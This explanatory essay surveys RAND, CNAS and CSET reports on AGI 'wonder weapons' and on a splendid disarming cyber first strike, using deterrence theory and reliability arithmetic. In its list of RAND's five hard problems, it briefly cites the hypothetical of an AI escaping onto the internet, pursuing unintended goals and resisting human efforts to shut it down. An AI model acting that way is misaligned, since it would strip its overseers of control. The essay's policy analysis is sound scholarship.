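# Think-tank reports on AGI "wonder weapons" and the disarming cyber first strike, 2023 to 2026

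## Think tanks, AGI and the logic of a first strike

Since 2023 a few American policy institutes have published studies of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect the military balance between states. RAND, a research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, has published the most. One danger its researchers list is a "wonder weapon", a military capability, made possible by AGI, that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Their usual example is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack on a rival's computer networks so complete that the rival cannot strike back. The idea combines hacking with the theory of nuclear deterrence.

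### What the researchers mean by AGI

RAND repeatedly defines AGI as having "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". Jim Mitre, then a vice president of RAND, gave this definition to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025).

Other people who write for RAND define AGI differently. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) note in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that experts still dispute the term. Some say AGI must perform every intellectual task a person can, while others care more about how quickly it would surpass human ability. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each chose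 their own definition, and most added that the system would act with some autonomy. These differences matter in war because a system that equals a good human hacker gives its owner more hackers, while one that far surpasses every human might give its owner attacks that no defender has thought of.

None of these authors commits RAND to a date for AGI. Mitre called its emergence "plausible" and the pace "uncertain and hotly debated". Smith and colleagues write that AGI "remains hypothetical". Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, allow that the threshold may be unknowable and write of AGI coming "whenever and however it arrives, if it arrives". They still argue for studying AI that matches or exceeds people as a technically credible possibility, because a government that wrongly ruled it out would have no ideas ready.

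### How a cyber operation works, and how it ends

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage someone else's systems. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reproduces a catalogue of fourteen stages of such operations, which the nonprofit MITRE Corporation (no relation to Jim Mitre) compiled from real attacks. Four steps are enough here. Suppose state A wants to be able to switch off state B's radar network.

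1. A's hackers find a vulnerability: a flaw in the radar's software or hardware, a careless setting, or an employee whom they can trick.
2. They build an exploit, which is code or a procedure that turns the flaw into a way in.
3. They gain access and keep it. They steal passwords, acquire higher permissions, move from the first machine to the ones that matter, and disguise their traffic as ordinary business.
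4. They cause an effect. They might copy the radar's data, falsify it, or shut the network down.

The fourth step can take seconds, but the first three usually take longer. Withers describes cyber operations as "tactically fast but operationally slow", because a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. Attackers who want to be able to strike in a crisis therefore tend to break in well beforehand and wait. Withers reports that, according to US intelligence agencies, Chinese state hackers have done this inside American critical infrastructure.

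Waiting is risky, because B can end the operation at any point before the effect. If B's engineers patch the flaw, the exploit stops working. If they notice the intruder, they can isolate the infected machines, change the passwords and restore clean copies. Even ordinary updates sometimes disarm an attacker by accident, as Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). He also observes that one or a few simple defensive changes can make an attack tool useless, which pushes its owner to use it while it still works. A missile still works after the enemy has photographed it, but Lohn notes that the owner of a cyber tool cannot show it off, because a defender who learns enough about the threat can remove it.

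Lohn thinks people overstate the second observation, since states do credit each other with good hacking teams without knowing which tools those teams hold. It is also unclear whether cyber weapons will stay so perishable. AI that speeds up finding and patching flaws would shorten the life of each exploit, but that matters less to an attacker who can make new ones on demand. In a shorter policy brief, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn expects AI to help aggressors recover lost access and replace "burned" capabilities, which defenders have already discovered. He also lists defences that do not depend on outpacing attackers, such as air-gapping (keeping a machine disconnected from outside networks).

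### Deterrence by second strike

Deterrence means persuading an enemy that attacking is not worthwhile. A defender can do this by denial, which makes an attack likely to fail, or by punishment, which threatens ruinous retaliation even if the attack succeeds. Nuclear deterrence rests mostly on punishment. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable the enemy's forces before they are used. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive.

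Suppose A and B now have nuclear weapons and, to use invented numbers, B has 100 missiles. A wants to seize an island that B holds, and its generals consider destroying B's missiles first. Their attack would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying each missile, independently of the others. On average five would survive, and the chance that none would is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. A would therefore be almost certain to face retaliation, and might lose several cities for the sake of an island.

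Even very reliable weapons can leave A at serious risk of retaliation. If the attack destroys each missile with 99 per cent reliability, A has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent reliability, A still faces about a one-in-ten risk of losing a city. B only has to keep a few missiles that A cannot be sure of destroying. It does not have to match A's forces or defend the island successfully. When both states have such missiles, neither gains by striking first, and strategists call the arrangement stable. If A could count on destroying all of B's missiles, B would have to give way in every dispute or fire early for fear of losing them on the ground.

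The calculation could change in two ways. First, the attack could become more reliable, or the attacker could shoot down the missiles that survive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes both possibilities: a "transparent ocean", in which sensors reveal where the enemy's missile submarines are, and a shield that stops missiles in flight. Second, the missiles might not survive or be destroyed independently. Missiles in separate silos, or submarines on separate patrols, mostly do. But if all 100 took their launch orders through the same software, a single flaw might stop them all from launching, and the attacker would face one obstacle instead of a hundred. This is why cyberattacks interest people who think about first strikes, although whether any nuclear force depends on shared software to that degree is a separate question.

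A disarming cyber first strike also reverses a common assumption in computer security. According to a National Academies expert consultation on AI and cybersecurity, defenders must protect every asset at all times, while attackers need to succeed only once. That holds for a thief, or for a spy who wants one good file. But a state that wants to disarm its rival must reach every means of retaliation, keep its access to all of them undiscovered until the chosen hour, and make every effect work at once, because the defender needs only one of those means to survive.

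### The institutes and what they publish

RAND, CNAS and CSET all write for policymakers, and none of them is a government body. RAND is by far the largest. According to its *How We're Funded*, it took in $469.7 million in the 2025 financial year, about two fifths of it from the US Army, the Air Force, the Secretary of War's office and other national security agencies. CNAS is a Washington think tank that specialises in defence and foreign policy, and CSET is a research centre inside a university. Their researchers belong to a small circle. Withers, writing for CNAS, thanks Lohn of CSET for input on the report, so where the two agree, their opinions are not wholly independent.

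Think-tank publications vary considerably in how much checking they receive, and RAND's vary the most. RAND's "Expert Insights" are essays in which researchers argue a position. RAND describes the series only as one that "presents perspectives on timely policy issues", for example on the page for *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The collection by Kreps and colleagues is in the same series, and its editors checked the spelling, edited lightly for consistency and otherwise printed the papers as submitted. RAND promises quality assurance for its research publications in general, so these essays may still be reviewed critically, but it makes its explicit promise of peer review for a different series.

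One footnote in Mitre's congressional testimony says that the opinions are the author's alone and should not be taken as RAND's, and another reads, "This testimony is not a research publication". The body sounds more institutional, as in "Our work has revealed". Mitre based the testimony on a February 2025 paper written with a RAND colleague, Joel Predd, which set out five hard problems that AGI poses for national security, the first being the wonder weapon. That paper was a RAND perspective, so the best-known statements of the idea come from the two kinds of document that RAND vouches for least.

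Research reports get more review. All of them "undergo rigorous peer review", according to RAND's page for *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). At an academic journal, an editor sends a manuscript to outside specialists and can refuse it, but peer review at RAND may not work that way. Smith and colleagues thank two reviewers by name and describe them as colleagues, which makes the review a real check by people who know the methods, but an in-house one.

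Both papers report on exercises in which RAND gathered people to play senior officials in an invented AI crisis. They appear in the research report series, so they have been peer reviewed. Reviewers can test whether the account is accurate and whether the conclusions follow from what the players said, but peer review is not evidence that the crisis is likely to occur.

CNAS takes no institutional positions and attributes the content of each publication to its author alone. CSET's policy briefs are short. Lohn's has about ten pages of argument and is backed by a much longer paper, in which he calls his own evaluations "preliminary and uncertain".

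### RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative

Most of RAND's work on this subject comes from its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, launched in December 2023. Mitre and Predd give the initiative's single key question as "How should the U.S. government respond to the potential emergence of AGI?" This question is framed from the American government's point of view and assumes there is something to respond to. That framing is legitimate, but it explains why the researchers spend more effort on what to prepare for than on how likely it is. The initiative has since become its own centre, with Predd as director, according to RAND. RAND (2026) appointed Mitre chief research officer, and his duties include upholding the institution's standards of quality and independence.

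RAND started this research on its own initiative, not for a government client, and pays for it from its own operating income and philanthropic gifts. The donors it names in the collection by Kreps and colleagues are Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Jaan Tallinn, Ergo Impact, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse and DALHAP Investments, some of whom recommended gifts rather than making them directly. Several, including Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, are known for giving money to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also paid for Withers's report at CNAS.

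The sums are large for this field. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, two months before the initiative began. Open Philanthropy later gave another $6 million, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, allocated to the Technology and Security Policy Center, the part of RAND that housed the initiative. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend both gifts, and the first went to several purposes, including a training programme and a centre for research on China, so neither figure is the cost of the AGI work.

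RAND says its donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". Some of what the initiative has published supports this. The collection that lists the donors also contains an essay by the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that AGI will not make a reliable disarming strike possible against a well-prepared nuclear state. A funder worried about AI is unlikely to have asked for that conclusion. But RAND's statement covers only findings and recommendations, and donors can also influence which questions get studied through what they choose to fund. Without gifts from people who take AGI seriously, RAND might well have published much less about it, for or against.

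## What RAND means by a wonder weapon

The phrase comes from a February 2025 paper by Mitre and Predd, which was the basis for Mitre's Senate testimony of the same title. Mitre and Predd describe the pace of AGI's emergence, and the world after it, as "shrouded in a cloud of uncertainty", which makes it hard for strategists to tell which threats to prepare for. In response, they list five problems that a government might face. Mitre suggested to the senators that the list could serve as "a rubric" for judging how the next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI.

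1. One state might suddenly gain a wonder weapon.
2. The balance of power might shift as armed forces take up AGI at scale.
3. AGI might help people without expertise to make dangerous weapons. Mitre imagines a "malicious mentor" that explains each step, though he adds that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one.
4. AGI might become an actor in its own right. Mitre's example is a program that escapes onto the internet, pursues goals its designers never intended and, in the extreme case, resists human efforts to switch it off.
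5. The race for AGI might itself bring on a conflict, because governments would act on what they believed about a rival's progress, whether or not it was true.

Wonder weapons come first on the list, but Mitre does not claim that they are the most likely or the worst danger. A wonder weapon does what its owner wants, so good control over AI does not remove this danger. In a June 2025 talk, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a government rushing to build a wonder weapon before its rival might neglect the work of keeping its AI under control.

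### The atom and the missing moment

Mitre and Predd compare AI with nuclear physics at the end of the 1930s. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, releasing a great deal of energy. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but knew of no element that would sustain one. Early in 1939 he and others found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. That August Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs.

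By then physicists could name the material and the reaction that would drive the weapon. They were unsure about much else, and Einstein thought a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to reach its target by boat. But a government that wanted such a bomb knew what to investigate first.

According to Mitre and Predd, AI has had no equivalent moment. Companies have built more and more capable models, but no experiment has shown a path from those models to a particular decisive weapon. People who compare AGI to the bomb usually mean that its effects would be as large. They may be right, but in 1939 Einstein could say what the weapon was and how it would work. Mitre and Predd therefore recommend searching for such a path. In the spoken version of his testimony, Mitre urged the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" by giving military operators access to AI, with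 enough computing power and on suitable networks, and letting them experiment.

Without a moment like the discovery of fission, AI might give less warning than the atomic bomb did. Hahn and Strassmann published their result, so physicists in several countries drew the same conclusion at about the same time. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, compares the two technologies. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft caught the radioactive debris on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe it. Air filters would not detect a rival's first superhuman AI, and the rival itself might take time to recognise what it had.

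Mitre and Predd's statement also dates from early 2025, and in June of that year Mitre still held that no wonder weapons existed. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has since written in the Financial Times that AI models "are now the decisive offensive and defensive tools in cyber space", according to the NonZero Newsletter. If McGuire is right, governments now know what sort of tool to build, and part of the contrast with 1939 no longer holds. But he calls the models decisive for defenders too, and a tool that helps both sides becomes a wonder weapon only if one side's version is so far ahead that the other side cannot make repairs fast enough.

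### Sudden, decisive and first

Mitre does not formally define "wonder weapon". The closest thing to a definition is in the testimony, which traces a possible first-mover advantage to "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". We can infer four conditions from this: AGI makes a new military capability possible, the capability appears suddenly, it is decisive, and one state has it before the others do.

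The word "capability" is broad enough to include wonder weapons that don't destroy anything. Besides the cyber strike, Mitre and Predd mention simulations that predict how a war would go, highly autonomous weapons, and "fog-of-war machines", which make information from the battlefield untrustworthy.

Suddenness could describe the AI, the weapon or the rival's discovery of it, and one can be sudden without the others. In a paper on US-China competition over AGI, CNAS (2026) divides the race into phases, including one in which a single state has AGI, but allows that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". Even if AI progresses gradually, the weapon could arrive abruptly. If a hacking system already reached nearly all of a rival's means of retaliation, a slightly better system that reached the rest would leave the rival unable to retaliate.

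"Decisive" is the vaguest word of the four, since a weapon might decide a battle, a regional war or the ranking of the great powers. The consequences Mitre lists are a disrupted military balance "in key theaters", a greater risk that the capability will spread, and a faster technological race. These are grave, but they fall well short of world domination. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two outcomes that "decisive" could cover. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence remains intact, whereas one with a "strategic monopoly" also overturns the nuclear balance and has its rivals at its mercy. Mitre's description fits subnuclear dominance better, especially because the retaliation his cyber strike disables is a cyberstrike, not a nuclear one.

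*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) attributes a "dominance doctrine" to one group of AI experts, who hold that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI could neutralise every opponent cheaply and then keep its position. The paper illustrates the doctrine with a list of examples taken from both Mitre and Predd's RAND paper and *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects such an advantage to be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". The merged list is a poor guide to what RAND means by a wonder weapon. It includes bioweapons and new weapons of mass destruction, whereas Mitre and Predd discuss weapons of mass destruction mainly as something that AGI might put within reach of nonexperts. It also combines Mitre and Predd's claim that AGI "might" enable a wonder weapon with Aschenbrenner's forecast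 of overwhelming superiority.

The first country to build a wonder weapon has an advantage only until others catch up. Mitre's worry about proliferation implies that he does not expect the owner to remain the only one permanently. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years. The NonZero Newsletter puts the current American lead over China in AI at about seven months, which would leave much less time to make an advantage last, unless AI speeds up its own development enough to widen the gap.

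### The other examples

The cyber strike has received the most attention, but the other examples show that a capability can meet some of the four conditions without meeting the rest. War simulation could, for instance, let a state reliably predict the outcome of a war. The state would then know which disputes to press and which to avoid, and its rival might never find out why it kept choosing well. This capability could be sudden, secret and very valuable, but it would not be decisive on its own, because a weak state that foresees its defeat would still lose if it fought.

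Autonomous weapons have the opposite problem. Large coordinated drone swarms could certainly decide a battle, but someone has to manufacture, transport and maintain them, and factories making millions of drones are hard to hide. Even if a software breakthrough came overnight, building the swarm would take longer.

Fog-of-war machines might protect the side under attack. The Modern War Institute essayist imagines an AI that splices fake images into a satellite feed, corrupts automated detection systems, and impersonates people in a nuclear chain of command. Underwater drones might also copy the signature of a missile submarine, which would make a state's second strike safer because an attacker could not tell which contacts were real. The essayist therefore expects advanced AI to speed up the old contest between hiding and finding without ending it, and suspects that a decisive lead in that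 contest would be "both fleeting and hard to assess in real time".

"Wonder weapon" covers capabilities with quite different effects on deterrence, so whether one is destabilising depends on which capability it is. A perfect cyber strike would remove an enemy's ability to retaliate, while a perfect deception system might guarantee that its owner could retaliate.

### Inventing a technology and adopting it

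Mitre and Predd treat the systemic shift in power as a separate problem from the wonder weapon because adoption plays a different role in each. According to Mitre, the history of military innovation suggests that being able to adopt a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. He cites *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later helped edit the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues. Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers are one of his cases. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan built the carrier fleets that dominated the Pacific war.

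Mitre describes the possible shift in terms of three contests: forces that hide against sensors that find them, small numbers of accurate weapons against large numbers of cheap ones, and centralised command against command that leaves decisions to local units. AGI could change the balance in any of them. If it made sensors much better at finding submarines, for example, every navy would have to rethink how it operates, and the navy that adapted best would gain the most, even if another country had built the AI.

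The Modern War Institute essayist argues against the nuclear analogy using the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who gives a reason to expect AI's effects to be slow. Technologies with broad uses, such as electricity and the internet, took years or decades to spread, and a state's ability to absorb them often mattered more than its ability to invent them. The bomb's effect, by contrast, was immediate and visible to everyone. In Ding's account, even a very powerful AI might change little until people had made many complementary innovations.

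If Horowitz and Ding are right about the general pattern, a wonder weapon is an exception to it. The best candidate for one produced by AGI is a capability that its owner can use without much reorganisation. Software fits this description better than drones or submarines do. It costs almost nothing to copy, and an AGI might supply the skilled labour that a cyber force would otherwise take years to train. But a cyber force also needs access to the right foreign networks, knowledge of how the target works, and commanders willing to rely on the result. Mitre's advice to put AI on suitable networks and in the hands of operators is also about adoption. AGI might shorten all of this work, but the claim that it will shorten it to nearly nothing needs an argument, and the historical evidence that Mitre cites suggests otherwise.

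Both a wonder weapon and a shift in power can be called "decisive". According to the published summary of his June 2025 talk, Mitre said successful adoption could bring a "decisive strategic advantage", but he classed this as a shift in power rather than a wonder weapon. With a wonder weapon, the advantage comes from a single capability and arrives before rivals have time to adjust.

### Four older weapons

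Radar, tanks and code-breaking are all reputed to have won wars, and the atomic bomb has the strongest claim of any weapon to have ended one. None of them involved AI, but they show how demanding the other three conditions are.

The atomic bomb comes closest to meeting them. Japan had no warning of what would hit Hiroshima, no defence, and no bomb of its own. Its government announced its surrender nine days later, though historians dispute how much this was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet declaration of war, which came between them. Horowitz's two costs help explain the speed. The bomb required an enormous industrial effort but hardly any change in the armed forces, and one specially trained bomber group dropped both weapons. The bomb was much less useful against the Soviet Union. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, and in 1948, when the United States still had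 a monopoly but only a small stockpile, he blockaded West Berlin anyway. The bomb was decisive against an exhausted Japan but not against the Soviet Union, which suggests that decisiveness depends on the relation between two states and is not a property of the weapon.

Radar does not meet the test of being first, because Britain, Germany, the United States and several other countries developed it independently in the 1930s. Some German sets were excellent. Britain's advantage in 1940 came from the telephone lines, human observers and control rooms that turned scattered reports into orders for fighter pilots, so adoption mattered more than invention. A later British invention, the cavity magnetron, made much smaller and sharper radars possible and gave the Allies a lead. But using it helped reveal it to the Germans, who recovered one in early 1943 from a bomber that had come down near Rotterdam.

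Britain was the first country to use tanks, and German soldiers had never seen one before the battle of the Somme in September 1916. Britain sent fewer than fifty, and many broke down before they reached the German line. At Cambrai in November 1917, several hundred tanks broke deep into the German defences within a day, but German counterattacks retook most of the ground. Germany built only about twenty tanks of its own design in that war. In 1940 it defeated France, which had more tanks, by grouping its own into armoured divisions with good radios and close air support.

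Code-breaking is the closest historical parallel to a cyber strike because it depends on a hidden weakness in the enemy's own system. Polish mathematicians first broke the German army's Enigma cipher in 1932, and Britain built on their work to read much of Germany's wartime radio traffic. Harry Hinsley, who worked at the British code-breaking centre and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, thought this had shortened the war by at least two years. But a change to the enemy's system could suddenly end the advantage. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the British could not read their messages again until December. Meanwhile, German code-breakers were reading some of the Allies' convoy signals. The British also sometimes had to avoid acting on what they knew in order to keep their code-breaking secret,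 and a state with a splendid cyber strike would face the same constraint until it attacked.

These are only four cases, and Mitre and Predd could fairly reply that a machine able to do the work of many experts is unlike any of them. Still, they put the burden of argument on anyone who expects a wonder weapon, since even the atomic bomb met all the conditions only against an opponent that was already losing.

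### What the cyber example does

Mitre offers the splendid first cyber strike as an illustration, introducing it with "for example" and "what might be called". He does not describe how the strike would work, estimate its chances, or explain how the attacker would know that it had found everything. In his footnotes he cites a magazine article on the uncertain pace of AI, Horowitz on adoption, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on loss of control, but nothing for the wonder weapon. He told the senators that "our work has revealed" five hard problems, but RAND's finding, if it was one, was that the problems are worth planning for, not that AI could carry out the strike.

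An illustration is still useful because it shows readers what would count as a wonder weapon and makes an abstract worry concrete enough for planners to use. But it is hard to refute, because a critic who shows that this particular strike is impossible has ruled out only one example. Critics therefore have to ask for more than Mitre offers. A defender of the claim would need to specify the target, explain how an attacker could be confident of disabling all of it, and show that the owner's lead would last long enough to matter.

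The cyber strike example has nevertheless spread further than the category of wonder weapons. The Washington Times (2025) quoted it at length the day after the hearing. Wonder weapons also appear in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the US-China race as a game. It starts with a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting whatever the other does. In that version both states sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Adding destabilising wonder weapons to the model makes the competition worse. This result assumes that such weapons are possible and describes how two rivals would behave if they were available.

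## What a "splendid" cyber strike would disarm

In his Senate testimony, Mitre described a "splendid first cyber strike that completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike". He was referring only to a rival's ability to hack back, not to its radars, army radios or nuclear missiles, although anyone who knows where the word "splendid" comes from will probably think of the missiles first.

### Where "splendid" comes from

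Herman Kahn, the most notorious of RAND's nuclear strategists, listed in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) the military postures that a great power could choose, roughly in order of how well each would equip it for a general war. The list starts with a world government and a police force. It goes on through small nuclear forces that can only deter, and larger ones that add some insurance, to a "Credible First Strike Capability". The last two entries are "'Splendid' First Strike and no Limited War Capability" and then "Dreams".

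The quotation marks around "splendid" are Kahn's own. Strategists have since used the word for a first strike that leaves the enemy no meaningful retaliation. With a merely credible first strike, the attacker expects to suffer, but little enough that the enemy can believe it would attack if badly provoked. A state capable of a splendid first strike would hardly need forces for small wars, since it could threaten to win the largest war with almost no damage to itself. Kahn presumably combined the two halves of that entry for this reason.

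Kahn (1963), in *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate*, a report he edited at the Hudson Institute, later estimated how many Americans might die in retaliation if a strong American force of the 1970s struck first, with the population in shelters. If the Soviet Union had roughly 600 to 1,100 intercontinental missiles, its retaliation might kill fewer than 20 million Americans. If it had added 5,000 heavy, well-protected missiles, it could kill 100 to 200 million out of 225 million. Kahn thought the smaller figure might lend some credibility to an American threat to strike first. Neither outcome would count as a "splendid" first strike, and none of the report's fifteen strategies has that name.

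RAND kept using the word. Hoffman, Averch and colleagues (1963), in *Counterforce and Damage-Limiting Capability in Central War, 1970*, a secret report for the US Air Force, drew on studies in which American aims ranged from a purely punitive second strike to a "splendid" first-strike capability. They found that even a much larger American missile force would leave many of the Soviets' hardened missiles standing. Missiles in submarines at sea would also survive a successful strike on land. A lesser superiority seemed achievable, but they concluded that the United States could not regain anything equivalent to its early nuclear monopoly.

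A splendid cyber strike would differ in two ways from the nuclear strike Kahn described. A missile destroyed in its silo is gone for the rest of the war, but engineers may restore a wiped server within days. And one surviving missile can destroy a city, which no team of hackers has come close to doing. Lohn reports that many scholars think the effects of cyberattacks have been small and reversible, though he adds that this view may undervalue the information hackers steal. A splendid cyber strike is harder than a nuclear one because the attacker has to keep the victim's systems disabled, but it is also easier because the attacker may be able to tolerate a few surviving teams of hackers.

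### Three different targets

Suppose state A carries out the strike that Mitre describes, and state B's hackers can no longer reach anything in A. B still has its aircraft, ships and missiles, and it could bomb the building A launched the attack from. The US government has said since 2011 that it may answer a serious cyberattack by any necessary means, including military force. So a cyber strike could succeed completely in Mitre's sense and still start a war that A might lose.

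Mitre does not explain how such a limited victory would upset a regional military balance. The most likely explanation is that cyber retaliation threatens things that ordinary armies cannot easily reach. If B has hackers inside A's power grid and water systems, A's leaders may hesitate to hack B's ports and railways. If they could remove that threat, they could use their own hackers in a regional war without worrying about blackouts at home. The size of this advantage would depend on how much the fear of blackouts had restrained them.

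A could instead target B's conventional command and sensing networks, the radars, satellite links and headquarters computers that let its forces see and coordinate. Here A can often succeed by disabling much less than the whole network. An air raid needs a gap in radar cover along one route for one night, even if radars elsewhere in the country keep working. But the attack has to work at the right hour, and A gains little unless its aircraft are ready to fly through the gap.

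Nuclear retaliation is a third target, with its own networks and safeguards, and an attacker could tolerate almost no failure there. Mitre's sentence contains no claim about it. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* uses "splendid first strikes" in the nuclear sense, for attacks that destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces or cut off their command. A reader who confuses the two uses could wrongly conclude that RAND had predicted the end of nuclear deterrence.

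### Degrading, disabling and destroying

The 2018 American military doctrine for cyberspace operations has separate terms for how badly an attack hurts its target. Degrading a target takes away a percentage of its capacity. Disrupting it takes away all of its capacity for a time, which is what "disable" usually means in ordinary speech. Destroying it takes away all of its capacity irreparably.

Under the doctrine, whether something counts as destroyed also depends on how long the conflict lasts, since people can rebuild most things eventually. A three-week network outage would be a permanent loss in a two-week war but a temporary one in a two-year war. "Completely disables" is therefore ambiguous, because Mitre says that all of the retaliation would disappear but not for how long.

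Even a short outage may be useful if the attacker can follow it up. In *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a strike on nuclear command suppresses decisions for "a few minutes or hours", and the attacker uses that time to hunt for the remaining weapons. A cyber attacker would need a similar follow-up. While B's hackers were offline, A might bomb their offices, or find and remove whatever they had hidden in A's own networks. If A did neither, B would repair its computers and then retaliate, probably angrier than before.

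### Why it is hard to stop someone hacking back

To launch a cyberattack, a state needs only skilled people, or AI that can replace them, along with ordinary computers, an internet connection, tools and a way into the target. The tools can be kept on an offline drive in a safe, where hackers can't reach them. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written soon after Sputnik, criticized people for misreading the nuclear race as a matter of matching striking forces. It is easy to make the same mistake about cyber forces. State A might have a hundred times as many hackers as state B, human or artificial, and still fail to disarm it, because disarming B depends on what B has left after the attack.

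Some of what B has left may never have been on B's networks. North Korea has long stationed hackers in China and elsewhere, where they work over foreign connections. In December 2014, soon after the US government blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures, the whole country lost internet access for more than nine hours. Nobody has established the cause, and the outage was not an attempt at a disarming strike, but it would not by itself have stopped hackers working abroad. To reach them, A would have to attack computers in a third country, which might object.

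The hardest part of B's arsenal to remove may be its implants already inside A's networks, meaning code that intruders leave behind for later use. US agencies reported in 2024 that some of the Chinese hackers in American infrastructure, discussed in section one, had kept their access for at least five years. An implant does not always need orders from home. Shamoon, the program that wiped some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, had a preset start time. An implant could also wait for a regular signal and act when the signal stopped. In that case, A's strike on B's headquarters would set off the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

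A would therefore have to do much of the disarming at home, by searching its own power companies, ports and telephone exchanges. AI that is very good at finding flaws in B's networks should also be good at finding B's implants in A's, and Mitre's scenario looks more plausible if the attack and the search happen together. Hoffman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons. They found that better missiles alone would not do enough against a well-protected Soviet force, but that improved attack and defence together offered "substantial promise". Searching A's networks is slow, though, because private firms own many of them and some of the equipment is decades old. B might also notice its implants disappearing and use the rest while it could.

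AI could make B's retaliation more fragile if B comes to rely on AI hackers that run in a few enormous data centres, because A would then have a short list of fixed targets. But smaller models run on modest hardware, and a cautious government would keep copies of them elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of completeness

Suppose B has 200 separate systems for hacking back, including teams, servers, stores of tools and implants. This number and the other inputs below are invented. If each of A's attacks works 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. On average, two systems survive. For a 90 per cent chance of disabling all 200, each attack would have to work with probability 0.9^(1/200), or about 99.95 per cent.

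A would find it hard to know that its attacks were that good. It would need roughly 5,700 trials without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a method is 99.95 per cent reliable. It would have to run them on copies of B's systems, because trials on the real ones would alert B. The copies would be only as accurate as A's intelligence on the originals.

The list of targets could also be incomplete. Even if A had its 99.95 per cent weapon, a one-in-a-hundred chance that its spies had missed any given system would bring the chance of disabling all 200 back down to about 12 per cent. An AGI that wrote perfect exploits would not fix this, because A could not aim them at systems it had not found.

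Even if A disables all 200 systems, B could restore one quickly. Suppose B has a repair team for each system, and the teams take two days on average, with repair times that vary widely (following an exponential distribution). The first system would then be back after an average of 48/200 hours, or about 14 minutes. Real repairs probably have a minimum length, so the true figure would be longer. Still, B can hit back once its fastest team finishes, and A can't infer much about when that will be from the average repair time.

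These sums show how steeply the requirements rise, but they are not estimates of a real attack. In a book extract collected in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn wrote that even with tested missiles the results of attacks "are not really mathematically predictable", because no one can calculate the chance of extreme variations in performance. An AI-designed attack on an unfamiliar network would be even harder to predict.

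A good objection is that A may not need perfection. With 99 per cent reliability, the chance that at most five of the 200 systems survive is about 98 per cent. A's leaders might accept five surviving systems that can only deface some websites, but they might not accept one that can black out a large city in winter. So how complete the strike must be depends on how much harm each surviving system can do, which on present evidence is far less than a nuclear missile can do. But a strike that leaves a bearable amount of retaliation is closer to what Kahn called credible than to what he called splendid, and it falls short of Mitre's word, "completely".

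### When the systems share a flaw

A's odds improve if the systems share a flaw, as the hundred missiles in the first section might. If A has one attack that works on all 200 systems, and it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, A's chance of disabling everything rises from 13 to 99 per cent. If the shared flaw covers only 150 of the systems, A needs the shared attack and 50 separate ones to succeed, and its chance is 0.99^51, or about 60 per cent. If the flaw covers 190, A's chance is about 90 per cent. A few systems that differ from the rest therefore protect B better than many more of the same kind.

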